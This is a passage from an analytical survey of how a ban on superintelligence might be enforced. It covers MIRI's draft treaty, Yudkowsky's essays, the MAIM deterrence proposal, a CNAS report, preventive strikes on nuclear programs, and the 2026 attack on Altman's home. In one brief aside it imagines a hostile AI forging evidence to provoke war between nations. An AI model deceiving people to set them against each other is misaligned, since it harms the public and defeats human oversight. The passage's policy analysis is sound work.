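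The second version is the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which limits the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use. Developers would need approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations, and no run could exceed 10^24. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so the limit is less than a tenth of the compute used to train it.

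The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. A top-end chip, in the treaty's definition, performs 990 trillion operations a second. If a cheater ran 16 of them at full speed in a basement, the time needed to reach the ceiling would be

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. To cheat faster, they would need a bigger cluster, which is more expensive and easier to find. But if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, then after four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable system in about nine days, unless the treaty's limits on research slowed this down.

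The two versions differ over who is in charge. Under the book's draft, a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide most matters by majority vote. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. A council of two could probably act faster, but the rest of the world would have less reason to regard its decisions as law.

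Under the book's draft, a country that another member accuses of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council votes for an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what MIRI calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A country that uses force must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop. It must limit harm to civilians and end the attack once inspectors confirm that the threat is gone, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

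These are real restraints, but the draft has a serious gap. Any single member may attack if it decides that the evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards, when it can't be undone. With dozens of members, the most alarmed one would tend to act first, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. A vote beforehand would remove much of this danger but cause some delay.

The evidence could also be wrong. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. A hostile AI that wanted its human opponents to fight each other might forge signs of a hidden data center in a nuclear-armed country. Inspections would help only if the suspected country let inspectors in.

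### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, adds little about how a ban would work and mostly explains why he thinks state force behind one differs from what people usually call violence. Lawful force, in his sense, is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a short list of authorities whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't shoot them for not paying. This predictability doesn't require the law to be just. A peasant who must surrender two thirds of the harvest lives under a terrible law but knows how to stay safe. Yudkowsky thinks almost everyone could obey a ban on superintelligence without noticing it, because very few people were planning to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data center.

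In his North Korean example, diplomats would first tell the government, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, that its data center was terrifying the United States and China. A strike would follow only if diplomacy failed. He wants the warning to be this plain because he thinks wars often start when one side fails to foresee what the other will fight over. He mentions a view among historians that Hitler read Britain's courteous warnings about Poland in 1939 as conciliatory, and he thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake over Kuwait in 1990.

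A commenter on the essay accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else, since states often use force capriciously. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its force was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking, not because Parliament belonged to the state. This is a problem for a treaty run by two superpowers, because force would be predictable for other countries only if Washington and Beijing followed their own rules. On a council that acts by unanimous consent, either could presumably block a finding against itself.

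### Nuclear ultimatums

Critics of the TIME article ask readers to reverse the roles. Suppose China's leader declared that AI threatened humanity and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face airstrikes. Washington would almost certainly assume this was a bluff and refuse. After six months, China could either back down or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war, and neither would make AI less dangerous.

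This objection is persuasive against a sudden ultimatum, but Yudkowsky's proposal differs in two ways. The countries making the threat would have given up large training runs themselves, so they would not be asking the target to fall behind. They would also make the threat before anyone built the data center. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting, from compellence, one meant to make someone stop, and he thought compellence was usually harder. A country that had not yet broken the rule could comply quietly by building nothing. The objection is much stronger for a nuclear power that already had large data centers when the ban began and refused to join, because it would have to close them in public under threat of attack.

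Yudkowsky considered a similar case in his notes on the article. He wrote that if Russia refused to join and began building a large cluster, the allies should make sure Russia understood that they would strike even if it was certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He is right that a misunderstanding would be catastrophic. But clarity prevents a war only if one side then backs down, which is very hard when both governments have sincerely promised to fight.

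Other critics think the case depends on near certainty of extinction. One commenter on the forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the risk above 99%, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%. Under the expected-value condition, the case weakens gradually as the risk falls, so a person can be far from certain of extinction and still accept it. For example, if an enforced ban would remove half of a 20% risk, it would save 800 million lives in expectation. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would cancel this benefit only if the ban made such a war 16 percentage points more likely. If the risk were 2%, an increase of 1.6 points would be enough.

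These figures are for the ban as a whole. A strike on one Russian data center might carry a much higher chance of nuclear war than 16%, while removing only the part of the extinction risk that came from that site. To justify the strike, an ally would have to believe that the whole ban would collapse if Russia got away with its violation. It might collapse, since other countries would see that they could ignore the ban too, but it might survive if Russia was years behind and the allies could cut off its supply of chips.

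### Countries that never agreed

A small country that can't threaten anybody with nuclear weapons raises a different problem. If it never consented to the treaty, it would have the fewest protections. Uganda, for example, might stay out and build a large cluster to look for a cure for a disease that is killing its people. Under MIRI's draft, only members may own or operate the chips in such a cluster. If Uganda trained a model above the limits, it would be presumed under the treaty's definitions to be trying to build superintelligence. A member in the same position would have the right to explain itself and a procedure for settling the dispute. Uganda might get a request for information, but the draft doesn't guarantee it a hearing before the sanctions and the air raids.

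MIRI's draft treaty justifies the use of force as self-defense, on the grounds that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country. It invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed how early a state may act under that rule, and attacking a half-built data center would be acting very early. A commenter on a repost of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* knew of no treaty that allows force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks a member first. The commenter also rejected as unlawful the precedent Yudkowsky had offered, Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor. One defender on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons. He thought members of that convention might well use force against an outside country that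 openly built such weapons. That prediction seems plausible, but it doesn't show that using force would be lawful.

The Security Council offers a better legal route. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations and has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can authorize military action. If it adopted the ban, Uganda and North Korea would have to comply whether or not they had signed the treaty. But each of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto a resolution, so this route could be used against weak countries but not in the Russian case that Yudkowsky raised.

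States seldom go to war over a broken arms treaty, so force would be unusual even against a member that cheated. Usually they impose sanctions or stop complying themselves, and the fear of losing the other side's restraint helps deter cheating. But ending compliance in response doesn't work for AI. If China secretly trained a dangerous model and the United States responded by training one too, the world would have two dangerous models. That would defeat the purpose of the ban, so its supporters can fairly argue that they need stronger enforcement. Still, Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a secret project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

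### How much surveillance a ban would need

Many people who dislike the idea of a ban think only a worldwide police state could enforce it. The best-known theoretical version of this worry is in Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, though the paper is about dangerous technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

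Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve problems that require every country to cooperate. People's motives are also so varied that at least a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists found a way to make nuclear bombs from common materials. A few people in every million could then destroy the world's cities, and the police could prevent it only by watching everyone all the time. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he recognizes that such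 a system could help a tyrant stay in power forever. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true.

The underlying question in this dispute is whether superintelligence would be a black ball. Even if it would be, the amount of surveillance required depends on how easily people could build it. As long as building it takes thousands of specialized chips, governments need to watch only the chip factories and large data centers. The main danger is then a race between a few powerful companies and states, which in Bostrom's analysis calls mainly for stronger global governance. If an ordinary computer were enough, superintelligence would resemble the easily made bombs he imagines, and governments would have to choose between watching every home and accepting the risk.

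MIRI's plans are designed for the cheaper kind of policing, and in that form they would intrude on a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Inspectors would interview these people, and intelligence agencies would look for signs of secret work. Under the book's draft, governments would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A company training even a medium-sized model would have to report its code and data, and according to the *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. An American company would find that hard to accept, but it is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

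Surveillance could stay this narrow only if the restrictions on research worked, and those are the hardest part to check. Chip clusters are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat, while a researcher can come up with an idea at home. The objection that a ban needs a worldwide tyranny is therefore wrong about the near future, but it could become right later if the restrictions on research failed.

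### The nuclear precedent

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky responds to the charge of tyranny by arguing that people made the same mistake about nuclear weapons. Some thought in the 1940s and 1950s that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting them, he writes, but the nonproliferation regime slowed their spread for decades without one, and ordinary people never had to take orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to know how much of this the nonproliferation treaty achieved, because American promises of protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own bombs.

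The comparison holds best for the physical materials. Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium, and inspectors can keep track of both the chips and the uranium. The comparison also holds for the politics in one important respect. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they worked together against proliferation because neither wanted a nuclear war. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear superintelligence in the same way, they would not need to trust each other to cooperate.

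The comparison between a superintelligence ban and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails on how much cheating the world could survive. MIRI notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing the treaty, and that North Korea built them after leaving it. That is a respectable record for a nuclear treaty. But on Yudkowsky's view, a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, so a ban would have to work far better than the treaty he cites as evidence that a ban can work.

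A ban on superintelligence would also have to last while superintelligence got easier to build. Enriching uranium has never become three times cheaper every year, as AI training has. It also helped diplomats that nobody doubted what nuclear weapons could do after Hiroshima, and that seismologists on other continents can detect a test. A dangerous training run produces no such signal, and the country running it may sincerely believe that the result will be useful. On the other hand, nuclear diplomacy started after several countries already had the weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five of them keep it. A ban on superintelligence would require every country to go without something that none of them has yet, which is fairer and might be easier to accept.

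North Korea is an awkward example for Yudkowsky, because it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and no country attacked it. He could answer that a North Korean superintelligence would endanger everyone, while a North Korean bomb endangers only some cities. But North Korea's leaders would find the warning credible only if they believed that other governments saw this difference, and those governments do not see it yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement. In the *Summary*, MIRI suggests that the United States and China start with much less: jointly promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, counting their own chips, and giving each other advance notice of major training runs.

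## Sabotage and strikes between rival states, and the record of such attacks

Some people who consider attacking data centers have little fear of extinction but worry that a rival state will build very powerful AI first. They think a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would have good reason to wreck the project before it finished, with or without a treaty. Critics who treat talk of bombing data centers as proof that fear of extinction has gone too far overlook that someone with a p(doom) of zero can see the same reason to attack.

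The two motives affect extinction risk differently. A state that enforces a worldwide ban has given up the banned work too, while a state that attacks to stay ahead presumably continues its own project. If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, an attack to stay ahead does little to make anyone safer, unless the attacker uses the time it gains to slow down.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

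The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable them. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). Hendrycks, whose center published the extinction statement, has both motives.

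Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the core of the paper it discusses as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and so will stop it by force. That paper also gives advice on how to keep this from ending in war.

The forecast is based on what superintelligence might do for its owner. A state with superhuman AI scientists could design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Other governments could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American assurances would not reassure Russia, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Even allies might be alarmed, because a system that escaped its makers' control would endanger them too.

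The three most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems would do AI research and development without people, designing their own successors under very little human oversight. Hendrycks expects this to take months and to be noticeable from outside, which would give other states time to interfere. The paper's appendix names other AI abilities that might justify a response, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

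States would respond in stages, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker learn whether that step is enough before trying a harsher one.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this arrangement could be stable because frontier AI projects are easy to damage and expensive to protect. Data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a fragile chain of companies. A lab that spent heavily on fixing these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. A government that expects to lose its project also has less reason to start one. To keep a false alarm from turning into a war, they recommend that states tell each other what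 they would do at each stage, build data centers far from cities and open them to inspection. They also recommend that states avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, so the arrangement is stable only while all the states agree to leave their projects vulnerable.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would answer with a devastating strike. Hendrycks and Khoja play down the comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. They liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and they want it only to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to something more reliable.

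MAIM differs from an enforced ban mainly in who sets the rule. MIRI's draft treaty sets published limits that also bind the countries enforcing them. Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far, and each may keep developing AI until then. No one has to sign anything, which is a great practical advantage. But such force isn't lawful, because the target can't be sure in advance what will provoke an attack. The difference shrinks in the more ambitious versions of MAIM, which include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would never accept a voluntary halt without a way to stop cheats, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

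### Red lines that nobody can see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, agrees that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence. Abecassis, who also worked on the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted step without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can detect the crossing.
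3. They can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. They have the ability to carry out their threat.
5. They have the will to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm exceeds what the state stands to gain.
7. The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He thinks the main problem is where to draw the red line. If it lies at fully automated research, other states will react at the last possible moment, and recursive self-improvement might move too fast for them. An earlier line is hard to place because AI improves in broad and unpredictable ways. A model trained to program well will probably also be good at AI research, and developers can't say beforehand how good. Developers also often add to a model's abilities after training. Foreign governments have to judge all this from outside, through spies.

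A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. METR thinks AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which is some sign of this. If AI keeps taking over more of the work, research could become fully automated without Beijing being able to identify the day it happened.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of attack to demand them. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state is supposed to make the threat after its rival crosses the line, and no one can detect that without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous AI until its rival allowed inspections, but the rival would see that as blackmail.

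Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. States could begin with vague warnings and make them more precise through regular talks. If the talks failed, a state could use an early, mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far.

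The reply answers the demand for exactness, but it does less to solve the problem of detection. Everyone would notice a blackout across America, but a recursion would be harder to detect because it would take place inside buildings that already run AI research every day. A government that misread its rival would sabotage a project that had crossed no line.

### Whether sabotage can stop a determined state

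A state that detects a crossing must also be able to act on it. The MIRI essay argues that sabotage is unlikely to do much more than slow a project down, because developers monitor training closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-known success of this kind of attack, and it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis says that in the tabletop exercises he knows of, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and AI progress continued more slowly on both sides. These games are weak evidence about real attacks, because the sample is small, as he admits, and the players' choices reflect what they already believed about sabotage.

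A delay may not be enough to deter anyone if the prize is large. Suppose a state that holds back neither gains nor loses. If it races instead, its rivals stop it with probability s, at a cost K beyond what it would lose by giving up voluntarily. Otherwise it gains G. Holding back is the better choice only if

s·K > (1 − s)·G, which means s > G ÷ (G + K).

If the gain is ten times the cost, K, rivals have to stop the project about 91% of the time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or suffers a maiming attack, which amounts to setting K close to zero. On that view, sabotage deters a state only if it works almost every time, because a state that races might win and otherwise ends up no worse off than if it had stopped.

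Rivals can raise K by threatening targets beyond the AI project. Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, or by punishment, which makes it not worth doing even if it succeeds. According to the MIRI essay, MAIM would slide from denial into punishment, which is usually more dangerous because each side then threatens things the other values for their own sake.

The essay also allows that a government that dislikes large risks could decline to race even when the odds slightly favored it. And G depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Suppose a leader thought their own superintelligence had a 10% chance of escaping control, and that this would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. That leader would expect winning to do more harm than good, and wouldn't need to be deterred. Deterrence is hardest between leaders who see AI only as a weapon.

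Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney question how large the gain would be. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive advantage for either less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. They argue that racing increases the risk of nuclear instability and AI catastrophe, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. If they are right about domination, states would have less reason to race or to bomb a rival.

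Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state determined to race. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push a rival toward safer ones. To protect itself, a rival would have to spend money and effort on defenses, which would slow its research. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centers, other states would at least know its intentions. They don't believe any state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences against such opposition. This makes MAIM a way to gain time, and most of its critics accept that it could do that. The dispute is over whether the extra time is worth the added chance of war.

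### Will, and what the victim does next

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis have also argued that governments may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja find this implausible because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when little is at stake. That answers the objection well for spying and minor sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a president would order an air raid on a nuclear power.

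Nuclear deterrence also requires that enough of each side's weapons survive a first strike to hit back. Otherwise, a government in a crisis has reason to strike first. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage compares badly with nuclear weapons here, because retaliation is less reliable and victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor a known attacker, because a state that expects someone to disable its project has a reason not to start it, whoever the attacker would be.

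This leaves out retaliation. A country whose largest data center has burned still has its missiles and hackers, so it can do the same to the attacker. That threat might deter the first attack, as with nuclear weapons. But if both projects are near the threshold, the state that attacks first may be ahead until the victim finishes repairs, and it may judge that this is enough time. Striking first in a nuclear war brings no comparable advantage when both sides can retaliate. The attacker would also have to trust a nuclear-armed victim to retaliate only against data centers.

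The two sides disagree even about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same about a bid for superintelligence, and think sabotage can be legitimate self-defense. Each description fits part of the situation, and each government would choose the one that favored it. An outsider might accept a claim of self-defense from a state that had stopped its own work at the limit it was enforcing, but the claim is much less convincing from a state that was trying to pass that limit first.

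Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat this arrangement as one of four possible futures for AI. If states hold each other back by threats, they rate the danger of war as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the danger of losing control as high if governments leave companies alone or if the United States races for dominance. They argue that stability needs good visibility into AI projects and good prospects for sabotage, both of which are probably present while training takes many thousands of advanced chips. It also needs an odd level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for a foreign government to watch and damage them. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favor an internationally agreed halt, so their low rating for the danger of war under a halt deserves more skepticism than their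 high rating under mutual threats, which writers with different outlooks share.

### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026, an American think tank considered what the United States should do if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. The press described its report as a call to bomb China, but the headlines, the published report and the author's remarks about it differ.

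Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or is about to, and examines how that would affect rivalry between the United States and China. One of the nine recommendations in its executive summary is to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary doesn't mention military strikes.

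In the body of the report, Stokes went further and wrote that the government should study whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures are feasible. He thought that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI or close to it, Washington should consider extreme actions, including preventive strikes on the data centers involved. He also wanted planners to weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event in early September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials had to learn the science of nuclear weapons before they could make policy about them.

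So Stokes listed strikes among the options to study but did not recommend carrying any out. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) and Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) both kept the word "consider" in their headlines, though Wilkins's article began by describing the idea as bombing the data centers "to smithereens". A week later, Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) omitted the word from its headline and attributed the instruction to bomb to Stokes. An AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, described the option as a proposal by the whole think tank. Accounts of Yudkowsky's TIME article similarly mentioned the airstrike but left out his conditions for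 it.

Still, asking the armed forces to prepare for a strike is a political act that Chinese officials can read about in the news. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would answer such strikes with missiles on the American mainland, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but a nuclear power might plausibly do what he threatened. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

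The report also contains two findings that weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim in Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. A strike meant to stop a Chinese crash program might therefore start one, which is similar to what happened in Iraq.

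### Iraq before and after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Many people still cite the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reexamined it in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using newly available Iraqi sources to reconstruct what Iraq's nuclear program did before and after the raid.

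She found that Iraq had no organized nuclear weapons program before the attack. It had ambitions and was acquiring technology that might one day have helped, but Saddam Hussein had not committed the state to building a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Iraq started a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb instead. This route was slower and harder, and the program was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

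Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected to the United States, later said that the effort grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. The claims he made about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion turned out to be badly wrong, so these figures may also be unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that the raid had mixed effects doesn't depend on them. She judges that it closed one path to the bomb but made Iraq much more determined to find another.

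A defender of the raid can reply that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and would then have had a reactor as well, which no one can rule out. But the outside world didn't notice the secret program until Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled it. If Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, people might now cite the raid as the standard example of a failed preventive strike.

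### Other strikes on nuclear programs

Osirak is only one case, and it may be unusual. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, also political scientists, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they analyzed these cases statistically and found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had already fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. In a companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann asked whether wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities had slowed the programs.

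The effects of such attacks are hard to judge because nobody can observe the program that would have existed without them. Most attacks also took place during wars, when bombing and shortages were damaging the country in other ways. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 looks like a clearer success than Osirak, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria fell into civil war four years later, which would have disrupted any nuclear program.

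Fuhrmann and Kreps's first study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. The closest precedent for a strike on China is the attack on its nuclear facilities that American officials considered in 1963 and 1964, before it had tested a bomb. They sounded out the Soviet Union about helping but decided against attacking, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China ever since. Officials in 1964 also feared what China would do with its weapon, though those who expect superintelligence to be far more dangerous than a bomb will say that the precedent misleads.

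In the most recent case, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The strikes damaged Iran's equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, so the attackers knew much less about it than before. The strikes didn't settle the conflict, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

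Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran as their analogy for MAIM three months after the 2025 strikes. The analogy is fair, but Iran's case also shows that a first round of preemption can lead to a second, in which both sides have less information.

### What carries over to AI

Bombing a nuclear or AI program can't destroy the knowledge of how to rebuild it. AI is otherwise the harder target because a trained model, unlike a reactor, is a file that its owners can copy to several places. Destroying the building where they trained it then accomplishes little. An attacker who wants to stop a model from existing has to act before training ends, when it is least certain how capable the model will be.

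A country that lost a large cluster could also buy or make more chips, although American export controls would make this harder for China than for most. If the computation required for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate it has been, a country that took two years to recover would need only about a ninth as much computation to reach the same level, and so fewer chips.

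Concealment is harder to judge. A frontier data center is easier to find than a hall of centrifuges because of its power use and heat. But after one attack, a government would have strong reason to spread its chips over many smaller sites or put them among ordinary commercial computers, even though this would make training slower and more expensive. Iraq accepted a worse technical route after 1981 to preserve secrecy, and a state that thought its survival depended on AI would probably do the same.

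The nuclear record may understate what a strike could do. Delaying a country's bomb by two years gains its enemies only two years. But in a race where the leaders are months apart, a one-year delay could decide who gets superintelligence first. This makes a strike more tempting to a state that wants to win. A one-year delay is much less useful to people who fear extinction, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues think learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades.

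### Data centers in the 2026 Iran war

States have now attacked data centers in war, although not to stop anyone from building AI. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Amazon, drones directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings, cut their power and caused fires, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage.

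Amazon's cloud services in the region failed or slowed down, and so did those of some banks and payment companies that relied on them. Cloud companies guard against accidents by spreading a region's computers over several sites, so that others can take over if one fails. This protects against a burst pipe or a power cut, but an enemy can hit more than one site on the same night. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers in other parts of the world.

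Many customers could do this because copies of their software existed elsewhere, so the attacks disrupted services for ordinary people and businesses without destroying the software. A state that wanted to halt an AI project would face the same difficulty, and its opponent would have taken far more care over its backups than a payments company does. An attacker with better weapons than Iran's drones could certainly destroy more buildings, so the episode doesn't show the most that a strike could achieve.

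The damaged data centers belonged to Amazon, an American company, but stood in two Gulf states, whose residents lost services. American and Chinese companies both use data centers in other countries. If the two governments began attacking each other's AI projects, some of the first attacks could hit countries that had no such project and had threatened no one.

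## Whether believing in the danger commits anyone to violence

Private individuals can also attack AI projects. Critics of AI safety have argued for years that anyone who sincerely expects AI to kill everyone should be willing to use violence against the people building it. Nearly everyone they say this to rejects the argument. It became much less hypothetical in April 2026.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

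Authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. on April 10, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed AI's danger to humanity and threatened Altman.

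California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Those charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs in federal law. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender says he was in acute psychosis during the attack and called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). No court had convicted him of anything as of July 8, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors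 must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

Two days after the fire, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the house. Some commentators called this a second attack on Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* quotes OpenAI's statement to Fox News that the incident was unrelated and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting Altman's home.

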